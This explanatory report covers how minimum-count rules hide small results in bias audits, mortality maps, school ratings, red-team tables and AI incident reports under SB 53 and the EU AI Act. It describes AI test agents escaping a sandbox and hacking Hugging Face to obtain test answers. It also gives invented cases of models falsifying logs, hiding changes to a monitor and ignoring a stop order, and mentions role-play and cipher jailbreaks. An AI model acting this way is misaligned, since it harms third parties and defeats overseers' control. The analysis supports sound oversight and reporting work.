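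The method of assigning race probably made that category smaller. Upwage didn't have the candidates' own answers, so it gave each person the most likely race for their surname. A Native American called Smith would count as white. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), prohibits inferred data in these audits, and Upwage itself recommends collecting the information directly. Upwage also suggests combining several quarters of results. That would help a small group reach a minimum count, but not a minimum percentage, because the total grows along with the group. For example, 412 out of 234,868 is the same share as 103 out of 58,717.

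Another company, Eightfold, avoided small groups by generating the data for a bias audit of its AI interviewer. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026) reports that there was too little real data on race. Eightfold therefore had a language model play the candidates, with names chosen to suggest each race, and produced 238 interviews for each of seven groups. A red team can equalise its categories in much the same way. But Eightfold's data show how the interviewer treats a language model with a particular name, and real candidates may differ in ways that matter.

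### Blank counties on mortality maps

When a table leaves out some counts, some readers will estimate them. *Estimating County-Level Mortality Rates Using Highly Censored Data From CDC WONDER* tested what happens when they do. It used heart disease deaths from 1980, which the government published in full because its rule for hiding small counts did not yet exist. The data cover 3,109 counties and six age groups. Nearly half of the more than 18,000 counts were below ten, so the modern rule would have hidden them.

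The study compared the true death rates with estimates made as if those counts were missing. One common method gives each hidden county the average rate for its state and age group, even if the county had no deaths in that group. On the resulting map, which combined the six age groups, many rural counties in the upper Midwest had rates that were too high.

The combined estimates still correlated closely with the true rates nationwide, so the errors were easy to miss in a national summary but could mislead someone studying those counties. The overdose study described earlier, *Accurate spatiotemporal mapping of drug overdose deaths by machine learning*, used a better version of this method. It divided up the known number of hidden deaths, so its total was right, but counties with the same population still received the same estimate.

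Other researchers analyze only the counties with published counts. *Exploring the Association Between the "Big Five" Personality Traits*, a study of opioid deaths from 2014 to 2016, had complete death counts for 701 of 3,007 counties. In 2014, the published counts covered 23,923 of 28,647 deaths. The rule therefore hid only about one in six deaths, but it hid the counts for most counties because they had few deaths. Anyone who treated the remaining counties as typical would greatly overestimate the number of deaths in an average county.

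A minimum failure count selects red-team categories by their results in the same way. With a minimum of ten failures, the invented table would show fraud and hate speech, which have a combined failure rate of 8.6 per cent, and hide three categories with a combined rate of 6.2 per cent. A reader who assumed the hidden categories failed at the visible average rate would overestimate the rate for self-harm and underestimate it for biological weapons.

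### Pupils left out of school ratings

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required American schools to meet yearly targets for all pupils together and for each racial group. Each state set a minimum group size, with federal approval, and smaller groups had no separate target. *Analysis Finds Minority NCLB Scores Widely Excluded* (Olson and Jacobson, 2006) reports an Associated Press estimate that these minimums left about 1.9 million pupils out of their school's racial groups. The minimums excluded fewer than 2 per cent of white pupils, roughly 10 per cent of black and Hispanic pupils, more than a third of Asian pupils and nearly half of American Indian pupils.

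These pupils' scores still counted towards the school's overall target, and in most cases the school had to publish their group's results. The federal education department noted that about 93 per cent of pupils counted both in a racial group and in the school's total. But no school could miss a target because of the results of a group below the minimum size.

Minimums varied by state. Louisiana counted any group of at least 10 pupils. California counted a group of 50 to 99 only if it made up at least 15 per cent of the pupils tested, but it counted any group of 100 or more. This exception for large groups prevents the worst result of New York's rule.

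Lower minimums bring many more pupils into the ratings. *Ensuring Every Student Matters* (2018), by the advocacy group All4Ed, reports that when Ohio cut its minimum from 30 to 15, the number of schools responsible for Latino pupils' results rose from 436 to 902, and about 20,000 more pupils with disabilities were included. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the federal education department, found that a high minimum can also mislead people about where problems are. Elementary and high schools were less likely than middle schools to be identified for extra support for pupils with disabilities, partly because fewer of these pupils took the tests there. Some of the elementary and high schools left out had results no better than those of the schools that states identified.

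Education Next used 2014–15 enrolment at 26,710 elementary schools to calculate how much merging groups would help. These are the shares of third graders who would not count in any group under a minimum of 30.

| Pupils | No merging | Three grades combined | Two years combined | Four racial groups combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 38.9% | 12.4% | 18.2% | 16.0% |
| Hispanic | 26.5% | 8.6% | 12.5% | 15.1% |
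| American Indian or Alaska Native | 76.1% | 55.5% | 60.8% | 37.0% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 76.8% | 51.7% | 58.9% | 15.2% |

Combining grades worked best for the two larger groups. In the two smallest, more than half the pupils remained uncounted unless the school merged them with other races. Merging brought most Pacific Islander pupils into the ratings, but mainly as a small part of a group whose average could look fine while they struggled. Similarly, a red team that merges biological weapons with cyberattacks counts both, but the combined result could look fine even if the model did badly in one of them.

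Some people debating school minimums also confused privacy with reliability. Education Next points out that All4Ed, then called the Alliance for Excellent Education, cited a federal report about protecting privacy in published results to support a minimum of ten pupils. The report didn't address whether ten pupils are enough to judge a school.

### How to push a result below the minimum

A minimum lets whoever designs the table remove a bad result by splitting its category. Under a minimum of ten failures, the developer in the invented example could split its 18 fraud failures into 9 for telephone scams and 9 for online scams, and its 12 hate speech failures into two groups of 6. None of the new categories would reach ten, so the table would show only privacy, which had no failures.

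Under a minimum of ten trials, the developer could hide a category by stopping at nine. A percentage minimum allows it to hide a category without reducing the number of trials in it. Forty trials on biological weapons would be 8 per cent of a 500-trial test. If the developer added 2,000 easily written prompts about fraud, those forty would fall to 1.6 per cent, and New York's rule would let an auditor exclude them.

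A developer could make any of these choices for innocent reasons, which makes abuse hard to prove. Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor selects the data or models that give the most attractive results. New York's guidance lets employers limit the data to a region or period if the audit explains why, and that choice can determine which groups fall below 2 per cent. Gerchick and colleagues don't show that any auditor chose data for this purpose, but they did find audits that relied on applicant scores from a random-number generator, which can't be used to measure how a tool treats anyone.

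The temptation to merge or leave out small categories grows when a result has consequences. Education Week's *A Small Change in Special Ed. Rules Could Affect Equity, Accountability* (2025) describes a federal law that requires school districts with large racial disparities in special education to spend 15 per cent of certain funds on remedies. The law let each state decide what counted as a large disparity. A government investigation in 2013 found that some states had set the threshold so high that they identified few or no districts.

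Fixing the categories, trial counts and minimum before the test would stop a developer from splitting fraud after seeing 18 failures, but the developer could still plan around failures it expects. The states had set their minimum group sizes in advance, with federal approval, and a civil rights advocate still accused them of gaming the system. They already knew which groups were small and likely to miss their targets. A developer that has tested an earlier version of its chatbot could likewise plan nine trials in the category it expects to go badly.

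Advance commitments therefore work better if they require a minimum amount of testing. A developer that promises at least 59 trials in every category can't hide a weak category by testing it less. It would help if somebody else set the number, or if all developers used the same one. One critic of the school minimums argued that states would have chosen much more consistent numbers if they had really wanted statistical reliability. The developer should also publish the trial count for every category, including those whose rates it withholds, so readers can see which ones it tested little.

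Reporting results against two thresholds would give the people writing a report less to gain from choosing a particular one. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) propose showing each result under a strict research threshold and under a clearly labelled, relaxed one for executives and lawyers. A red-team report could keep both the rows that pass a strict reliability test and those that pass only a looser one, and mark which are which.

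### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between merging categories and reporting them separately. Each category keeps its own row, but its estimated rate moves towards the average, and small categories move furthest. A simple version is

estimated rate = (*x* + *mp*) ÷ (*n* + *m*)

Here *x* is the number of failures, *n* is the number of trials, *p* is the average rate and *m* is the number of imaginary trials the formula adds to each category, which are assumed to fail at the average rate. When *m* is 0, each category keeps its measured rate, and as *m* grows, every category's rate moves toward the average. The model of heart disease deaths described above likewise added imaginary deaths and people to each county.

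If *m* is 50 and the average is 7.6 per cent, the estimate for each category in the invented table includes 50 extra trials, 3.8 of them failures. For biological weapons, the estimate is (1 + 3.8) ÷ (8 + 50), or 8.3 per cent.

| Category (invented data) | Measured rate | Weight on its own result | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 9.0% | 80% | 8.7% |
| Hate speech | 8.0% | 75% | 7.9% |
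| Self-harm | 5.0% | 62% | 6.0% |
| Cyberattack help | 7.1% | 46% | 7.4% |
| Privacy | 0.0% | 29% | 5.4% |
| Biological weapons | 12.5% | 14% | 8.3% |

The table no longer makes it look as if the chatbot never fails on privacy, and one answer no longer makes biological weapons look like its worst subject. The statistician Charles Stein showed in 1956 that borrowing information across estimates in this way can make them more accurate overall than leaving each one alone. The estimate for an unusual category can still get worse.

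Suppose the chatbot had failed on 4 of the 8 biological weapons prompts. The overall failure rate would be 8.2 per cent, and partial pooling would lower the estimated failure rate for that category from 50 to 14 per cent. If the true rate were 14 per cent, four or more failures in 8 prompts would occur less than 2 per cent of the time, so partial pooling would mean attributing a probable emergency to chance.

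The result in that case depends heavily on *m*. An *m* of 10 would give 27 per cent and an *m* of 200 just under 10 per cent, so a developer could choose a large *m* to make a bad result look ordinary. Statisticians usually estimate *m* from how much the categories differ beyond what chance would produce. In the original invented table, the categories differ less than chance alone would typically make them, so a simple estimate would make *m* infinite and give every category a rate of 7.6 per cent. But 38 failures spread over six categories are too few to show that the true rates are equal.

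Evidence from schools is more encouraging. *Illuminating School Performance Measures* (Forrow, Gill and Starling, 2023) reports that partial pooling would let Pennsylvania lower its minimum from 20 pupils to 10 and still get more reliable results. About 61 per cent of schools could then assess at least one more group, and the number of multiracial pupils included would rise by 43 per cent.

A companion study, REL Mid-Atlantic's *Stabilizing School Performance Indicators in New Jersey* (2024), addresses the worry that pooling hides poor results in small groups. It cites hospital research that found pooling did minimal harm, and a study of teachers in one school district that found no statistically significant effect. Even with pooling, the New Jersey researchers had to drop graduation rates for Native American and multiracial pupils because six or fewer schools supplied data.

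The New Jersey model borrowed from more suitable data than the average in the invented table. It adjusted a group's score using the same group's results in other years and at other schools, not the results of other racial groups. The equivalent for biological weapons would be to use tests of earlier versions or similar chatbots on the same subject. If the failure rate in those tests had been 25 per cent, 4 failures in 8 trials would give an estimate of 28 per cent with an *m* of 50, twice the estimate based on fraud and hate speech.

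Earlier results can also become misleading. The New Jersey researchers excluded schools whose range of grades had changed by more than two, because the old scores might no longer describe the same kind of school. A developer that has replaced its safeguards against weapons requests has a similar reason not to borrow from the previous version's results. Whatever results it borrows from, it should print the raw count beside the estimate, because a reader who sees only "14 per cent" can't tell that the chatbot failed half the tests.

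## Serious incidents and results that are dangerous to publish

A raw count shows how often something went wrong but not how bad it was. Suppose a chatbot helps with fifty frauds in a year, and each costs the victim $2,000, for a total loss of $100,000. One incident that destroyed a billion dollars' worth of property would do ten thousand times as much damage. Yet a rule that suppresses counts below ten would let a publisher report the frauds but not the billion-dollar incident.

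The unreliability of a rate based on one incident is a poor reason to hide a billion-dollar disaster. If one such disaster happens in a year, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run average runs from about one every forty years to more than five a year. That range is far too wide for planning a county's stroke services, but even one billion-dollar disaster every forty years would justify an investigation.

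A count of one can represent an incident with serious consequences. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents in a closed environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack in November (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). According to Mission Local, about 700 agents took part, so a minimum count of ten would suppress the attack in a table that counts incidents but not in one that counts agents.

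### Washington State's exceptions

Health departments also come across small numbers that are too important to hide. The Washington State Department of Health lets staff give hospitals and other providers their own small counts to help them improve care. Staff shouldn't post these counts on the department's website, and the department warns that the public may be able to request them once they exist.

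The equivalent in red-teaming is an outside tester's report to the developer. No minimum count should apply to that report. In the invented example, the developer needs to know about the one failure in eight trials on biological weapons, including the prompt and the answer.

The department may also make an exception in an outbreak, releasing very small case counts if people need to act immediately to stop a disease from spreading. For AI, this suggests telling whoever can prevent further harm. If an agent is breaking into other companies' systems, those companies need to know, and so does any regulator that can order the developer to shut the agent down. If users can protect themselves, for example by cutting off the agent's access to their email, the public needs to know at once.

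The department also makes exceptions when public concern is high. When it investigates a cluster of illness, it may publish the number of cases, even if it is very small, to respond to the community and calm fears. California has had a similar situation with AI. A November press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), mentions "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Readers will reasonably want to know how many incidents there were and how serious they were.

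Staff need approval from senior management for these last two exceptions. They must explain why merging isn't enough and why the release won't compromise confidentiality, and in an emergency they get an answer within one to three days. Even with approval, the department recommends giving at most the person's gender, decade of age and county, and normally only "under 18" for a child. The exception therefore lets staff publish the number without details that would identify someone. A developer could similarly report that one person was hurt without describing that person.

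A company's managers may want to refuse such a request because the incident could damage the company. It is safer to decide in advance that incidents above a certain severity must be reported, however few there are. California has done this for reports to the state, but not for public reports.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's law on advanced AI, known as SB 53, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

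- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

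A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

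The developer must report each critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model.

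The public gets much less, because California's public records law doesn't apply to the reports. The office may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Each year from 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor a report containing "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything another law prohibits it from releasing.

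SB 53 does not set a minimum count for the annual report or define "anonymized" or "aggregated". None of its exclusions concerns statistical reliability, so the office would find it hard to justify omitting a figure just because it was small.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of the first report or of a method for compiling it. In August, California's list of reports due from its agencies, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed the January deadline but no filing. Cal OES's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, offered a confidential portal for submitting incidents but did not explain how staff would aggregate them. In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, still listed how to triage incident information among the choices facing the state.

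The first report may be nearly empty even without a minimum count. According to Mission Local, an official from the office said at a hearing in August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt. The attack might have counted as deception, but it would be hard to show that the attack demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap because they define critical safety incidents in the same way.

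The office replies that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is fair, but in this incident a developer's own agents escaped its test environment, which is close to what the law's sponsors feared. The governor's November recommendations include expanding incident reporting.

The chair of the committee that held the hearing also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If the January report lists no incidents, readers won't know whether none occurred, developers failed to report them, or the office withheld them. The office could clear up part of this by stating how many reports it received, reviewed and left out. The numbers received and reviewed may well differ, because members of the public can also submit reports, which the office doesn't have to review.

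### Three incidents at two developers

Suppose the office reviews three incidents in a year, and all of them meet the legal definition. The details are invented.

| Developer | What happened (invented data) | Type under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A | A model hid its changes to a program that monitored it | Deception |
| A | An agent managing medicines at a psychiatric hospital ignored an order to stop, and a patient got an overdose | Loss of control causing injury |
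| B | A model falsified the log of its own activity | Deception |

To be helpful, the office might label one row "loss of control, psychiatric hospital" and enter a 1 beside it. If Developer A is the only company whose agents manage hospital medicines, that label identifies it as surely as its name would. The label could also expose the patient. Suppose she has told her neighbours that an out-of-control AI agent injured her that year, but not where. If the table shows that the only such injury happened in a psychiatric hospital, they will know she was a patient there. A minimum of ten wouldn't reliably protect her, because they would learn the same thing if the row had twelve injuries and the table had no others.

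The office could avoid this by using only the types in the law and reporting one loss of control and two deceptions. The neighbours would then learn nothing about the hospital. Developer A could subtract its own deception incident and work out that another developer had one, but it wouldn't know which unless only one other developer could have had it. Even if it identified Developer B, a count of one doesn't obviously reveal a trade secret or a weakness in Developer B's security.

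A minimum of ten would remove both rows. Merging them wouldn't help, because they cover only three incidents, and the total would have to be removed too. The report would contain only zeros for the other two types. The office could combine several years, but at three incidents a year it wouldn't reach ten until its fourth report, in January 2030. By then the models involved in the first incidents would probably be long out of date.

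This would be stricter than Washington's rule, which exempts yearly statewide totals with no further breakdown. Under that exemption, California could print the total of 3. If it also printed the zeros, readers could work out that one of the remaining types had one incident and the other had two. Withholding the split would then protect very little, so the office might as well print it.

The office can describe in general terms what went wrong, but it should be more careful with dates, places and products, which can link an incident to a news story. After the attack on Hugging Face, people wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, how OpenAI detected the breach and whether there had been earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so the office might not have these answers even when an incident qualifies.

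Anonymity is pointless when companies have already disclosed their involvement. Hugging Face announced the attack itself, and OpenAI admitted five days later that its agents were responsible. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers a further disclosure by OpenAI. A table that suppressed counts below ten would hide those six incidents without protecting anyone.

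### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

European rules also require companies to report single incidents, and the deadlines get shorter as the harm gets worse.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Article 73 of the EU AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Relevant authorities | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
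| Longest deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | As little as 2 days, depending on severity | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or harm to critical infrastructure |

*Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes the code's requirements. Companies that sign the code must report much more than California requires, including who was affected, the chain of events and the root cause. They must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. California allows developers to amend their first report if they learn more, but doesn't require them to.

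Article 73 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes the Commission's September 2025 draft guidance, and AI CERTs summarises its three deadlines. The Commission planned further guidance on serious incident reports for 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but there is no sign yet of a final version.

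The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, changed the Act's timetable. The general starting date still applies, except to provisions with their own dates, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). But A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that companies now have until 2027 or 2028 to meet the main requirements for high-risk systems. Article 73 therefore probably has little practical effect as of December 2026. For now, the code matters more to developers of general-purpose models.

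The amendment also made the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the office will receive serious-incident reports. Reports about a developer's own chatbot should therefore go to one office instead of to separate national authorities. That office can notice when two countries have each had one similar incident, which neither country could see from its own count.

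### Results that could help an attacker

A developer may also want to withhold a result because someone could use it to cause harm. This risk is separate from the risks of identifying a victim or misleading a reader, and a minimum count is a bad way to deal with it.

In the 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic staff read every group description before passing it on. They removed or redacted a small share of the groups in each study.

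| Study | Share of groups removed or redacted | Share of conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures exclude the groups for one question. Anthropic removed them all because it suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

Staff checked the groups for problems with quality, privacy and safety. Anthropic shared the vast majority of the groups that described misuse. In these, it redacted only how users got around its safeguards and left in what they were trying to do. The researchers got a brief reason for each removal or redaction, but the published percentages aren't broken down by reason, so the share that Anthropic withheld to prevent misuse could be much lower than the table suggests.

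All these groups had already passed Anthropic's minimums for accounts and conversations. The Stanford study had 891 groups and about 250,000 conversations, so staff removed or redacted roughly 17 groups at most, covering about 10,700 conversations. Those groups averaged more than 600 conversations each, far more than ten. A minimum count high enough to remove groups of that size would also have removed a great deal of harmless material.

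A minimum on failures can even hide the less dangerous results and leave the more dangerous ones visible. Suppose the developer in the invented example breaks down a later test by method of attack. Role-play succeeds in 45 of 60 trials, and writing the request in an obscure cipher succeeds in 3 of 60. Under a minimum of ten failures, the developer would withhold the cipher result and publish the role-play result, which is more useful to attackers because it shows them which method to try first.

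How much a result helps an attacker depends mostly on how specific it is. An attacker who reads "1 of 8" on biological weapons learns that the chatbot can fail, which may encourage further attempts, but not how to make it fail. Naming the method would help the attacker more, and printing the prompt would help most. A working prompt is equally dangerous whether the developer found it in eight trials or eight thousand. Publishing the chatbot's harmful answer may also be dangerous, unless the same information is easy to find elsewhere. SB 53 similarly excludes from catastrophic risk any information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

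Developers can therefore usually publish the count and withhold the method. SB 53 lets them redact the safety documents it requires them to publish when this is necessary to protect public safety, national security, their cybersecurity or their trade secrets, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A developer could do the same in its red-team table by printing "1 of 8" with a note that it has withheld the prompt for public safety. Printing only "c" would hide a number that is fairly harmless to publish.

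The name of a category as narrow as "requests written in this particular cipher" reveals the attack method, and any count published beside it, whether zero or 500, could help an attacker. The developer could use a broader name, such as "encoded requests", and still publish the count.

The danger can also fade once the developer has fixed the fault. The old prompt may then be safe to publish, and other researchers can use it to check whether the fix works. Arnold and Llerena argue that outside experts were invaluable in analysing the attack on Hugging Face, and that governments should be able to warn vulnerable companies about software flaws. A prompt that defeats one chatbot may well defeat others, so the developer should warn its rivals and give them time to respond before publishing it.
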